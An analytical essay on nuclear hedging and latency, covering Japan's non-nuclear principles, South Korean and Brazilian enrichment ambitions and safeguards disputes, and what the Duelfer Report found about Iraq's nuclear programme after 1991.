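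The ban has never been as strict as it sounds. In 1960 Japan and the United States secretly agreed that American ships carrying nuclear weapons could pass through Japan without prior consultation, and such ships may have visited until the early 1990s. In 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that if Japan's security ever depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed American vessel, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it, at the risk of its own political survival, and explain the decision to the public.

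North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. Within days, Shoichi Nakagawa, policy chief of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), called for a discussion of whether Japan should have nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the government would keep its non-nuclear principles. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, flew to Tokyo to repeat the American promise to protect Japan, and Japanese policy did not change.

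In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Abe raised the idea of nuclear sharing, in which the United States would station nuclear weapons permanently in Japan and give the Japanese government a part in decisions about their use. An LDP study group considered the idea in March and rejected it as "unrealistic", concluding that it would increase the risks to Japan and serve no national interest.

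The current round began on 11 November 2025, when a member of parliament asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi whether the principles would stay in Japan's three main security documents, which her government was about to revise. She said the government was keeping them "as a policy guideline at this stage", but would not say what the new documents would contain. Her reasons are fairly clear from her 2024 book, in which she wrote that even if Japan kept refusing to possess or produce nuclear weapons, the ban on their entry was "not realistic" for a country that expected American nuclear protection. Her refusal to commit was therefore mainly about letting American nuclear weapons into Japan.

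In December 2025 an unnamed senior official went further, telling the press that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. In *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, Albessard (2026) identifies the source as an adviser to Takaichi, but treats the remark as an example of a minority opinion that has surfaced repeatedly since the 1950s. The remark is not evidence of what the cabinet wants, but it matters that someone with that opinion was advising the prime minister. Albessard also thinks the fringe that openly advocates a bomb is gradually widening.

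Takaichi told reporters in Nagasaki on 9 August 2026, the anniversary of the atomic bombing, that her government still upheld the three principles as a fundamental policy and would meet its NPT obligations. She again declined to discuss the wording of the documents. Ten days later the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* quoted a source in the Japan Innovation Party, the junior coalition partner, as saying that her office had asked the party to "go a step further" on the principles because the LDP could not say such things itself. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in making Japan look dangerous, relayed the story in *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), but the original reporting was Japanese. Takaichi's Nagasaki remarks, published in full in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press Regarding Her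 Attendance*, are consistent with a plan to keep the principles and add an exception.

The government now seems to be heading that way. In October Takaichi told parliament that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported on 10 November that the government was considering an exception for emergencies, based on Okada's 2010 statement. The revised documents are due by the end of the year and had not appeared by 6 December. That day the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said on television that he did not rule out including the exception, and a Communist Party leader called it absolutely unacceptable, as Lin (2026) reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

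If Japan adds the exception, it will put in writing a position that its governments have held since 2010. There is a practical reason to do so now, because the United States is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its attack submarines, which visit Japanese ports. It expects to deploy the missile in the early to mid-2030s. Neither the missile nor the exception would bring Japan closer to having its own bomb.

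Japanese opinion on the principles also depends on how pollsters ask. In an *Asahi Shimbun* poll of August 2025, 69 per cent agreed with upholding them, but in a *Nikkei* poll that December, 46 per cent wanted to uphold them and 39 per cent wanted a review. Takaichi's remarks may have changed some minds between the polls, but people also find it easier to agree with a familiar principle than to choose it over an alternative. Neither poll measured support for a Japanese bomb, since many people who favour a review presumably want what Takaichi wants.

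### The war with Iran

Iran was the best-known example of a hedging state until the United States and Israel attacked it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst quoted by the Korea Economic Institute, thinks it had put itself in the worst possible position, close enough to a weapon to provoke a preventive attack but unwilling to build the weapon that might have deterred one. A South Korean or Japanese official could conclude either that latency is dangerous and a country should stay well away from the threshold, or that Iran's mistake was to stop before it had a bomb.

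China, Russia or North Korea could act after a country decided to build a weapon but before it had one, so the danger depends on how long that would take. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year, and that a plutonium weapon would probably take up to two years. South Korea would need more than two years just to produce the fissile material, though Panda thinks its engineers may be further along with the weapon itself.

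The war gave Seoul new arguments for its request, and there is little sign that it made the government more cautious. Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that South Korea imports about 94 per cent of its energy, and that 70 to 72 per cent of its crude oil comes from the Middle East, much of it through the Strait of Hormuz. The disruption there strengthened the case for nuclear power. It strengthened the case for enrichment less, because domestic enrichment cannot replace the oil used by ships and lorries, and South Korea can still buy enriched uranium from countries far from the Gulf.

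The military effects were more serious. The United States moved missile defences from Asia to the Middle East while pressing Seoul to take on more of its own defence. On 11 June the Nuclear Consultative Group met in Seoul and again promised South Korea a nuclear umbrella. South Koreans noticed, however, that its statement left out an earlier warning that a North Korean nuclear attack would lead to the end of the regime. The war therefore gave Seoul more reason to want its own fuel cycle, while distracting the United States, the one government whose consent it needed.

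The war's effect on Japan is harder to find. Takaichi's refusal in parliament and the official's remark about possession both came in late 2025, before the fighting of 2026 began, so the war did not start the debate, though it may have helped prolong it.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

Anger about the 1970s is a poor explanation for when these debates break out. Park's programme ended decades ago, but the debates peaked in 2006, 2022–23 and 2025–26, each time after something new had happened. That anger also can't explain the Japanese debates, because Washington largely gave way over the Tokai plant and Japan had no weapons programme for it to stop.

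Resentment does help to explain what South Korea asks for. In negotiating the 2015 agreement, Seoul complained that Japan had long-term American consent to reprocess and South Korea did not. Park's ministers had made much the same argument in 1975, and Orta notes that South Koreans still make it. But the unequal rule still applies, so people can object to it without remembering how it began.

The timing of some debates fits North Korean and Chinese threats very well. Japan's 2006 debate started within days of a North Korean nuclear test. In 2022, a few months before Yoon spoke, North Korea adopted a doctrine allowing pre-emptive use of nuclear weapons. The timing fits less well in 2025, when North Korea had not conducted a nuclear test for eight years, although both the North Korean and Chinese arsenals had kept growing.

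The change by 2025 was in the United States. Trump had suggested during his 2016 campaign that Japan and South Korea might need their own nuclear weapons. After he returned to office in January 2025, Japanese analysts worried about his interest in a deal with China, and his National Security Strategy that November did not mention North Korea's denuclearisation. Doubt about American protection is therefore the explanation that best fits the latest debates, and it also fits the 1970s, when Park began his programme after an American division left. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the threats, because people worry more about an ally's promises when their enemies are getting stronger.

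Some of the talk about building a bomb is bargaining. Yoon's remark worked well as a bargaining move, whether or not he meant it as one, since he had the Washington Declaration within three months. Albessard suggests that Japanese leaders who say their country could build a bomb may likewise be seeking firmer American guarantees. Lee's government is bargaining too, but for cooperation on nuclear submarines, and talk of a bomb hurts that effort. It has proposed a law against using submarine fuel in weapons. Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned in June 2026 that rhetoric about nuclear arms could complicate the submarine talks, according to Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*. Bargaining isn't the whole explanation, though, because South Korean interest in the fuel cycle spread to Yoon's opponents after he had his declaration,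 when it should have faded.

### Lasting residue or fresh response

An interest in nuclear technology left over from coercion should survive quiet periods and changes of government, whereas a response to danger should weaken when the danger does. By this standard, South Korea's interest in enrichment and reprocessing looks more like a result of coercion than its enthusiasm for a bomb does. Seoul pressed for both technologies from 2010 to 2015 and is pressing for them again under a president from the other side of politics. But there has been no quiet period to check against, because North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and has gone on building missiles since. South Korea's commercial reasons for wanting the two technologies have also lasted throughout.

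Comparing South Korea with a country that faced similar dangers without being forced to stop also tests the residue claim. Japan is the closest match, and its politicians are much less open to a national bomb, as the claim predicts. But Albessard attributes the difference to North Korea, whose border is less than 100 kilometres from Seoul, and to the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which has no South Korean equivalent. Those two causes could easily explain the whole difference.

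Japan already has an enrichment plant and American consent to reprocess, so its leaders never have to campaign for either. South Korean leaders have to ask Washington, repeatedly and in public. Coercion may therefore have made South Korean interest in latency more visible than Japan's without making it any stronger. Anyone who judges hedging by how much public debate there is will overestimate it in the coerced state.

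The fuel negotiations could provide better evidence than the speeches. Connery describes how South Korean companies are already arranging to invest in an American supplier's enrichment capacity in Ohio and to buy enrichment services from it. If deals like these secured the country's reactor fuel at a reasonable price and Seoul dropped its request for a plant at home, the commercial explanation would look right. If Seoul still insisted on its own plant, hedging would become more likely, though prestige or distrust of foreign suppliers could also be the reason. We would then need internal papers to learn why Seoul wanted the hedge. If officials mainly cited North Korean missiles or Trump's reliability, that would suggest a response to present danger, while repeated references to the cancelled French plant would be the first good evidence of a grudge.

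## Brazil's enrichment, naval reactor and refusal of wider inspection

Brazil already has the enrichment industry that South Korea's government is asking for, and built it after foreign suppliers had repeatedly refused to help. Unlike South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, Brazil has no nuclear-armed neighbour and no foreign protector that it fears will leave. If Brazil has been hedging, it has done so without the motive that best explains hedging in those three cases.

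### The parallel programme

Brazil was first denied enrichment equipment decades before it had anything like a weapons programme. In the early 1950s Admiral Álvaro Alberto, head of the national research council, ordered three experimental centrifuges from West German scientists, but the Allied occupation authorities impounded them.

The refusals of the 1970s mattered more. In 1974 Washington stopped guaranteeing fuel for some of the foreign power reactors it had agreed to supply, including planned Brazilian ones. Brazil's military government turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to sell it up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States objected but could not stop the deal. For enrichment, the Germans offered a jet-nozzle process instead of centrifuges. It used a huge amount of electricity and never became commercially useful. In 1978 a new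 American law ended fuel exports to countries that, like Brazil, did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear work.

The armed forces responded with a secret programme outside safeguards, later called the parallel programme. According to the encyclopedia article *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, the navy's part began in 1979 under the codename Chalana, and the dictatorship was dissatisfied with the technology it was getting. Navy engineers built centrifuges in São Paulo and then at Aramar, in the nearby countryside. The air force worked on laser enrichment, and the army worked on a type of graphite reactor well suited to making plutonium.

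In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* revealed that the military had also drilled a shaft about 320 metres deep at an air force base in the Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Unlike centrifuges, which can make submarine fuel, the shaft had no use in a submarine programme, and a nuclear test is by far the most natural explanation for it. Brazil (2015) maintained at that year's NPT conference that it had never developed nuclear weapons. That is true if it means that Brazil never finished a bomb, but somebody in the air force was evidently planning for one.

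Outside pressure therefore helped create Brazil's latency, because each refusal strengthened the navy's case for building centrifuges at home. Argentina, Brazil's traditional rival, also contributed by secretly building an enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983.

### Who closed it down

José Sarney, who in 1985 became the first civilian president in two decades, let the programme continue. In September 1987 he announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium, after telling Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín. The two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants within a year. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, went to Cachimbo to close the shaft in front of the cameras. He also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which Brazil had long claimed a right to carry out.

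The settlement with Argentina had begun under military rule. In 1979 the two countries ended a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. In July 1991 their elected governments signed a bilateral agreement that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which keeps common accounts of both countries' nuclear material and sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants (ABACC, *Agreements and Statements*, 2016). That December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which came into force in March 1994 and put all of this material under IAEA safeguards as well. When Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, it had already accepted most of what the treaty required.

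Foreign governments did influence these decisions. In August 1990 West Germany announced that it would provide new nuclear supplies only to buyers that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. Brazil's nuclear power programme depended on German firms. Three months later Collor and his Argentine counterpart, Carlos Menem, agreed to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA. American controls on exports of advanced computers and rocket technology gave Brazil another reason to look trustworthy.

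But suppliers had been refusing Brazil for fifteen years by then, and its programme had grown throughout. The larger changes were that the generals had left office, the country was deep in debt, and Argentina no longer looked like a threat. Brazil and Argentina also designed their own inspection agency and stayed out of the NPT for several more years, which a government that was simply giving in would not have done. Brazil's restraint was mainly voluntary, though the suppliers probably made it happen sooner.

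### What Brazil kept

The parts of the programme that were useful only for a bomb produced nothing, but the navy kept its centrifuges. Centrifuges of the same design now also run in a civilian plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, which opened in 2006. By the early 2020s the state fuel company had finished the plant's first ten cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. They can enrich enough uranium for about 70 per cent of the annual fuel for Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two power reactors.

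A year's fuel for a reactor of that size takes roughly 75,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, so Resende's capacity is probably around 50,000 units a year. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent takes about 5,400 units for each significant quantity, so Resende could in theory make enough for about nine bombs a year. But its operators would first have to rearrange the pipework in view of inspectors, and they would have no stockpile of bomb material to start from. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear holdings, lists Brazil as having no plutonium stock and having cleared its highly enriched uranium.

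The navy's official reason for enriching uranium is to power a nuclear submarine. The current submarine programme dates from 2008 and, according to Zona Militar, covers four conventional submarines of a French design and one nuclear-powered one. The nuclear submarine is named after Álvaro Alberto, the admiral whose centrifuges the Allies impounded. The navy is building a prototype of its reactor on land at Aramar. Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE PARA A CONSTRUÇÃO DO SUBMARINO* reports that in September 2026 the state engineering firm Nuclep finished its share of a test hull section, which the builders will use to test their materials and welding before they start on the real hull.

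Brazil's nuclear submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy wants another $194 million a year for it (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). Its funding has been erratic. The navy's nuclear programme was the largest military investment of 2025, at 1.4 billion reais, four times the previous year's amount (Gonçalves, 2026, *Projeto nuclear da Marinha lidera gastos militares do Brasil*). In July 2026 the government froze 1.43 billion reais of the navy's budget, which threatened both the submarine and a frigate programme (Rojas, 2026, *Brazil Navy Budget Freeze Threatens Nuclear Sub Program*).

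### The screens at Resende

In early 2004, while Resende was still under construction, IAEA inspectors found its centrifuges hidden behind panels. Brazilian officials refused to remove the panels, saying that the machines contained valuable industrial secrets. Some foreign critics suspected that the panels hid a design copied from Urenco, the European enrichment company. The dispute was awkward for the IAEA, which was then pressing Iran to open its centrifuge plants.

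Inspectors can account for uranium without seeing the centrifuges by weighing the material that enters and leaves the plant and measuring how enriched it is. But this only works for uranium they know about. If an operator secretly fed in extra uranium, or added pipes to draw off a more enriched product, inspectors would need to see the equipment around the centrifuges to notice. They also find it harder to estimate how much a plant could produce if they can't examine the centrifuges themselves.

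On 25 November 2004, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle with Brazil that would allow credible inspections while protecting commercially sensitive parts of the plant (IAEA, 2004). Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept the centrifuges covered. This arrangement was sensible for checking a declared plant, but it could not help inspectors find an undeclared one. The search for undeclared plants became the main issue in Brazil's later argument with the IAEA.

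### Why submarine fuel is different

Ordinary safeguards depend on inspectors being able to recheck the same material, which they cannot do while it is in a submarine in the South Atlantic. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives but not nuclear propulsion, so the standard safeguards agreement lets states withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls this a loophole and worries that it will set a precedent, since Australia and South Korea also want nuclear submarines.

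Brazil's version of the rule, Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, applies "special procedures" to nuclear material while a submarine or prototype reactor is using it. In a working paper for the 2022 NPT conference, Brazil (2022) presented this as a different way of applying safeguards, not an exemption. Its 1991 agreement with Argentina defines naval propulsion as a peaceful use, and ABACC will record the quantity and composition of the material the navy is using. Used fuel will return to ordinary safeguards once it reaches long-term storage, and Brazil has no reprocessing plant and no plans for one. Rauf, however, thinks the Brazilian and standard provisions are essentially the same. Whether Brazil or Rauf is right will depend on what the procedures let inspectors do, which is still under negotiation.

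Brazil has promised to use low-enriched uranium, but this can mean anything up to 20 per cent, and enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Australia will use weapons-grade uranium, but its reactors will arrive sealed, with enough fuel for the life of the boat, and it has promised not to enrich. Brazil will make its own fuel and, by Rauf's estimate, replace it every seven to ten years or sooner. It could divert some at each refuelling, and its engineers know how to enrich it further.

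To prevent this, Rauf proposes that inspectors be present whenever the navy loads or removes fuel. They would seal the hatch of the reactor compartment and check the seal whenever the submarine spent more than a week in port. Instruments at the enrichment plants would continuously monitor the enrichment level. These measures would make it hard to remove fuel unnoticed, at least while the submarine was in port, but the navy may consider some of them too intrusive.

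The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the talks. Brazil opened them in December 2021 and sent a first proposal in May 2022. The IAEA answered that November with an outline. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated designs for the prototype reactor, and inspectors tested a way to check the building without seeing its secrets. Japan's representative noted at the November 2025 Board meeting that the talks had accelerated (Shimizu, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025).

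They had still not produced an agreement by May 2026, when Brazil (2026) told the latest NPT conference about regular consultations to develop the procedures. Any agreement will go to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the Board must approve it. Australia's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* supports this route and opposes any parallel process, because Australia thinks one would expose technical decisions to political influence. Australia has an interest here because it will need a similar arrangement for its own submarines.

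### The refusal of the Additional Protocol

Brazil has never signed the Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA look more widely for undeclared nuclear work. Brazil is legally entitled to refuse, as its 2022 working paper and 2026 statement both emphasise, but its reasons for refusing are more open to dispute.

One of Brazil's reasons for refusing wider inspection is the slow pace of disarmament. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made progress towards giving up their arsenals. Brazilian diplomats regard the NPT as a bargain that only one side has kept, and they have a point, since Article VI commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament and several of them are now expanding or modernising their forces. But refusing wider inspection is a poor way to press Washington or Moscow, neither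 of which will give up warheads to get inspectors into Aramar. The Additional Protocol would also reassure mainly other non-nuclear states, which have no arsenals to reduce.

Industrial secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse the protocol. The protocol lets a state protect commercial information by restricting what inspectors see, much as Brazil and the IAEA agreed at Resende. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all run centrifuge plants with the protocol in force. Brazil could reply that its centrifuges also belong to a military project, and that inspectors who may ask to visit a wide range of workshops could learn about the submarine. This is a fair concern, but Brazil could negotiate over it, as it is already doing for the reactor.

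Brazil also complains of unequal treatment, arguing that states that have given up nuclear weapons should not keep receiving new obligations while the states that have them accept few. It says it is already among the most heavily inspected countries in the world, and its working paper describes the Brazilian navy's plants as the only military facilities under IAEA safeguards. The complaint about inequality is justified, but the claim about inspection is less convincing because ABACC and the IAEA mostly check the same declared material. The IAEA reports each year that it has found no diversion of *declared* nuclear material in Brazil, whereas it can report that *all* nuclear material in Japan, which has the protocol, remains in peaceful use.

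The protocol made a difference in South Korea, where scientists admitted to their secret enrichment only when it was about to let inspectors take samples. Its absence in Brazil is more serious because of the submarine. Anyone who diverted naval fuel would need a hidden plant to enrich it further, and the protocol is the IAEA's main tool for finding such plants. Rauf therefore wants Brazil to ratify the protocol, or at least to grant similar access to anything connected with the submarine.

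Other governments have done little to penalize Brazil for refusing to sign the Additional Protocol. When the main nuclear exporters tightened their rules on selling enrichment technology in 2011, they accepted a regional inspection system like ABACC as a temporary substitute for the protocol. Brazil may also be withholding its signature to trade for something, such as lenient inspection procedures for its submarine.

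### Hedging, status or industry

The usual tests for hedging give mixed results. Brazil looks a little like Iran on cost, since it has only two working power reactors and could buy enriched uranium abroad for less than it has spent learning to make it. But it has large uranium deposits, and suppliers did cut it off in the 1970s. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva stressed national sovereignty as he defended peaceful enrichment and uranium exports during a visit to a navy laboratory in August 2026 (Bahia Notícias' *Lula defende enriquecimento de urânio para fins pacíficos e acelera submarino nuclear*).

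Secrecy and military control were strong evidence of a weapons motive in the 1980s, when the plants were hidden and the air force had its shaft, but they are weak evidence now. Inspectors visit the plants, and although the panels at Resende hid machines, everyone knew about the building. The navy also has an obvious reason to run the project, because it wants a nuclear submarine.

Brazilian leaders' statements at home are more worrying. In 2003 Lula's science minister, Roberto Amaral, said that Brazil should not give up any nuclear knowledge, including how to make a bomb. The government disowned the remark. In 2009 Vice-President José Alencar argued openly that nuclear weapons would bring Brazil more respect. Some senior politicians have liked the idea of a bomb, but no known document shows that any government since 1990 has kept the centrifuges for that purpose. Japan's Foreign Ministry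 left much better evidence of hedging in 1969.

Alencar was mostly talking about respect, and a desire for status explains Brazil's record better than fear does. All the countries that now operate nuclear submarines also have nuclear weapons, and Brazil hopes to join them without building a bomb. Status also explains why successive governments have refused the protocol so firmly, even though accepting it would do them little harm. Brazil's latency is probably a by-product of its wish for an independent nuclear industry and a prestigious navy, although a few officials have surely noticed that the centrifuges could also enrich uranium for weapons.

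Brazil is another case that fits the residue claim poorly. It gave up its weapons work mainly by choice, yet it kept far more enrichment capacity than South Korea or Taiwan, which had to stop under threat. Coercion still had a lasting effect in Brazil. The supply refusals of the 1970s failed to prevent enrichment, and they still give Brazilian politicians a good reason to fund it.

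## Iraq's nuclear knowledge after 1991 and the Duelfer Report

The United States stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons by threatening to withhold things they wanted from an ally. Iraq was an enemy, and it lost its nuclear programme to a war, followed by twelve years of sanctions and inspections far more intrusive than the NPT requires. If states still want the bomb after coercion, we should be able to see that in Iraq.

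Outsiders also know more about Iraq than about the other cases, because foreign armies captured its officials and files. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), a team of American, British and Australian specialists, investigated what had happened to the country's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its findings are usually called the Duelfer Report, after Charles Duelfer, the former UN inspector who directed the later part of the investigation.

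### A secret programme inside the treaty

Iraq, an NPT member, first tried to obtain plutonium for a weapon, and in the 1970s it bought French and Italian nuclear facilities that might have let it produce some. Israeli aircraft destroyed its French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq never replaced it. The strike did not end the programme but led Saddam Hussein's government to turn to enriching uranium in secret.

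Iraqi scientists studied nearly every known method of enrichment and got furthest with two. One was electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to bend a beam of uranium so that the lighter uranium-235 lands apart from the rest. Iraq began building a large plant for it at Tarmiya in late 1987. Work on the other, the centrifuge, was slow until German engineers brought European designs to Baghdad in August 1988. That month Iraq also started building a site at Al Athir for designing and producing the bomb.

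After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a single bomb. It planned to take highly enriched fuel from research reactors that the IAEA was inspecting and enrich it further in 50 centrifuges. The plan failed, partly because Iraq had only one centrifuge working on a test stand. When the programme stopped in early 1991, it employed several thousand people, but the Tarmiya plant had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. The Iraq Survey Group still thought Iraq had been within a few years of a weapon.

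### What the inspectors destroyed and removed

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition for Iraq to resume oil exports. According to the IAEA's later summary, the Council told the agency to destroy, remove or render harmless anything Iraq could use for nuclear weapons, including its research and manufacturing sites.

Iraq left the secret programme out of its first declaration. In late May, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the programme, ordered staff to collect the equipment and papers that revealed treaty violations, and the army hid this material. Inspectors seized parts of the electromagnetic machines that summer, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment work. In September the inspectors found a large cache of programme documents. According to FAS, Iraqi officials took most of it back by force, held it for about six hours, and later said they had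 used the time to remove some of the papers.

The IAEA had the Al Athir site demolished between April and June 1992. Photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show Iraqi workers at Tuwaitha, the main research centre, pouring concrete into the sealed boxes in which scientists had handled radioactive material. Iraq told the IAEA in 1997 that all the reactor fuel had left the country in 1991 and 1994. Robert Kelly, who led an IAEA team, already thought in 1993 that little was left to find. He said in Down To Earth's *N weapons destroyed* (1993) that bombs, inspections and disruption had pounded the programme "into the ground".

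Kelly was broadly right about the equipment, but Iraq was still holding back information. In August 1995 Kamel defected to Jordan. The government could no longer control what the inspectors would learn, so it handed over many centrifuge documents and admitted to the crash programme. By October 1997 the IAEA believed it had a coherent technical picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA (1997) reported to the Security Council that more than 40 joint inspections of sites with relevant equipment had found nothing forbidden. But the agency never received the full set of centrifuge designs that the Germans had supplied. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

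### Keeping the scientists together

In March 1992 Iraq dissolved PC-3, the organisation that had run the electromagnetic and bomb-design work. Kamel spread its staff and the centrifuge engineers among the state's arms companies, often in whole groups. One scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that the purpose was to keep researchers together for a future weapons programme. Some of the new work used their old skills. At the Ibn Sina company, for example, chemists purified phosphoric acid and separated rare-earth metals by methods similar to those used to extract uranium and reprocess fuel.

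The government barred the former weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country and raised their pay in the late 1990s. It also linked the arms companies to universities, where older scientists could train younger ones. The companies sponsored about 40 university research projects in 1997 and about 3,200 in 2002.

The Iraq Survey Group accepted that either of two motives could explain the transfers. Iraq may have been hedging, or it may have wanted to keep its best engineers because its factories had been bombed and its economy was collapsing. Iraqi officials also disagreed about what Saddam wanted. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran the arms industry from 1997, recalled that in 2001 or 2002 Saddam ordered the head of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, Fadil al-Janabi, to keep nuclear scientists together there for new projects. Janabi remembered asking Saddam, in about March 2001,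 to let him gather his former colleagues at the commission. He said Saddam told him to wait because the arms companies needed them.

Saddam may have changed his mind. But the nuclear chapter of the Duelfer Report opens with an order to keep the scientists together. The chapter presents the order as a quotation from Saddam, although its text attributes it to Huwaysh's memory. In Janabi's version, the bomb-makers' other jobs came first, which fits less well with a plan to rebuild the programme.

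The projects are just as ambiguous. Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had led the bomb-design group, worked from 1999 on a rail gun, an electromagnetic weapon meant to shoot down aircraft. Iraq's rail-gun researchers used very fast switches of a kind a nuclear bomb also needs, but the Iraq Survey Group found no connection with a bomb programme. Huwaysh was also suspicious of new machine tools for the Atomic Energy Commission, which he believed were unusually precise. But the employees who chose them called them "cheap Taiwanese machines" that were prone to break, and Iraq had declared them to the UN.

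### The barrel in Obeidi's garden

In 1991 Mahdi Obeidi, who had directed the centrifuge programme, buried a barrel in his garden containing a set of drawings and some of the hardest parts to make. These were more useful than experience, and he did not tell IAEA inspectors about them, though they interviewed him as late as 2002.

After the invasion, Obeidi was number 66 on a classified American list of 200 wanted Iraqis. Fearing arrest, he used a satellite phone to call David Albright, a former IAEA inspector in Washington, who helped him trade the barrel for the CIA's protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*. The CIA (2003) announced the find on 26 June and relayed Obeidi's claim that he had hidden the material under a secret, high-level plan to restart the weapons programme once sanctions ended.

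David Kay, another former inspector, who was then advising the CIA, said that no normal international inspection could have found the barrel (The Washington Times, 2003). The White House presented the find as evidence that Iraq had been concealing weapons programmes, while the IAEA took it as proof that nobody had revived the nuclear programme (Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find*). Both had a point. Obeidi had concealed forbidden material, but a government rebuilding its centrifuges would probably have dug up the drawings.

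A second scientist came forward in August 2003. He had worked on electromagnetic separation, and near his home he had hidden technical reports, a mass spectrometer, blocks of very pure graphite and a part from inside one of the separation machines. He said nobody had specifically told him to hide them, though he believed his supervisors knew.

The Duelfer Report is inconsistent about whether the government ordered any of this. Its key findings describe both men as apparently acting on their own, but a later passage notes that they claimed official approval. Obeidi said that Kamel approved the hiding in 1991, that Saddam's son Qusay confirmed the order in 1992, and that he heard nothing more. Both Kamel and Qusay were dead by the time the report appeared, and the Iraq Survey Group warned that its witnesses tended to blame these two. Obeidi was also bargaining for his safety. But in 1991 Kamel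 did order a senior scientist to keep at least one set of the programme's documents, so the first part of Obeidi's story is plausible. There is no good evidence that the government still had plans for the barrel ten years later.

The barrel would have saved Iraq some design work, but not much of the industrial effort. According to the Iraq Survey Group, a new programme would have had to redevelop the manufacturing methods, build thousands of centrifuges and produce tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Iraq had lost its plants for making that gas.

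### How the investigators worked

Duelfer recalls in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* that the US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence commissioned the Iraq Survey Group. Its members visited sites, read captured documents and questioned officials, and had trouble with all three. Looters had stripped many of the sites, and from about November 2003 insurgents made travel dangerous. The group thought it was in most ways less able to gather information than the UN inspectors had been.

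Staff in Qatar scanned about 36 million pages and examined roughly a third of them, choosing those that seemed relevant. Then another 20,000 boxes arrived, roughly doubling the material. Most analysts stayed in Iraq for only a couple of months, and the chaplain was the only member present from the beginning until the drafting of the report.

The senior prisoners had reasons to lie, since they feared prosecution and some feared Saddam's supporters. They lived together in a camp near Baghdad airport and could discuss the questions among themselves. Saddam spoke to a single interrogator over several months. He had been offered nothing for cooperating and cared mainly about how history would judge him.

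### What rests on evidence and what on inference

The group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, that nobody made a concerted effort to restart it, and that Iraq's ability to do so decayed from then on. Physical evidence supports these findings well. Bombs had destroyed the main plant for extracting uranium, and the group found no new plant for converting or enriching it. In June 2004 a joint team from the IAEA and the occupying forces accounted for Iraq's known uranium.

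Captured documents support the same conclusion. In May 2001 the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi told Baghdad that it had turned down a Ugandan businessman offering uranium. It had explained that Iraq did not deal in such material and, because of sanctions, was not concerned with it "right now". The
words "right now" could mean that the government was waiting for a better moment, or a diplomat may have used them just to put off a seller.

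The finding that Iraq's nuclear knowledge decayed is partly a judgement, because nobody tested the scientists. The judgement is reasonable, since they had spent twelve years mostly on other work, and senior members of the old programme told investigators that reviving it would have been impossible in the conditions of 2002.

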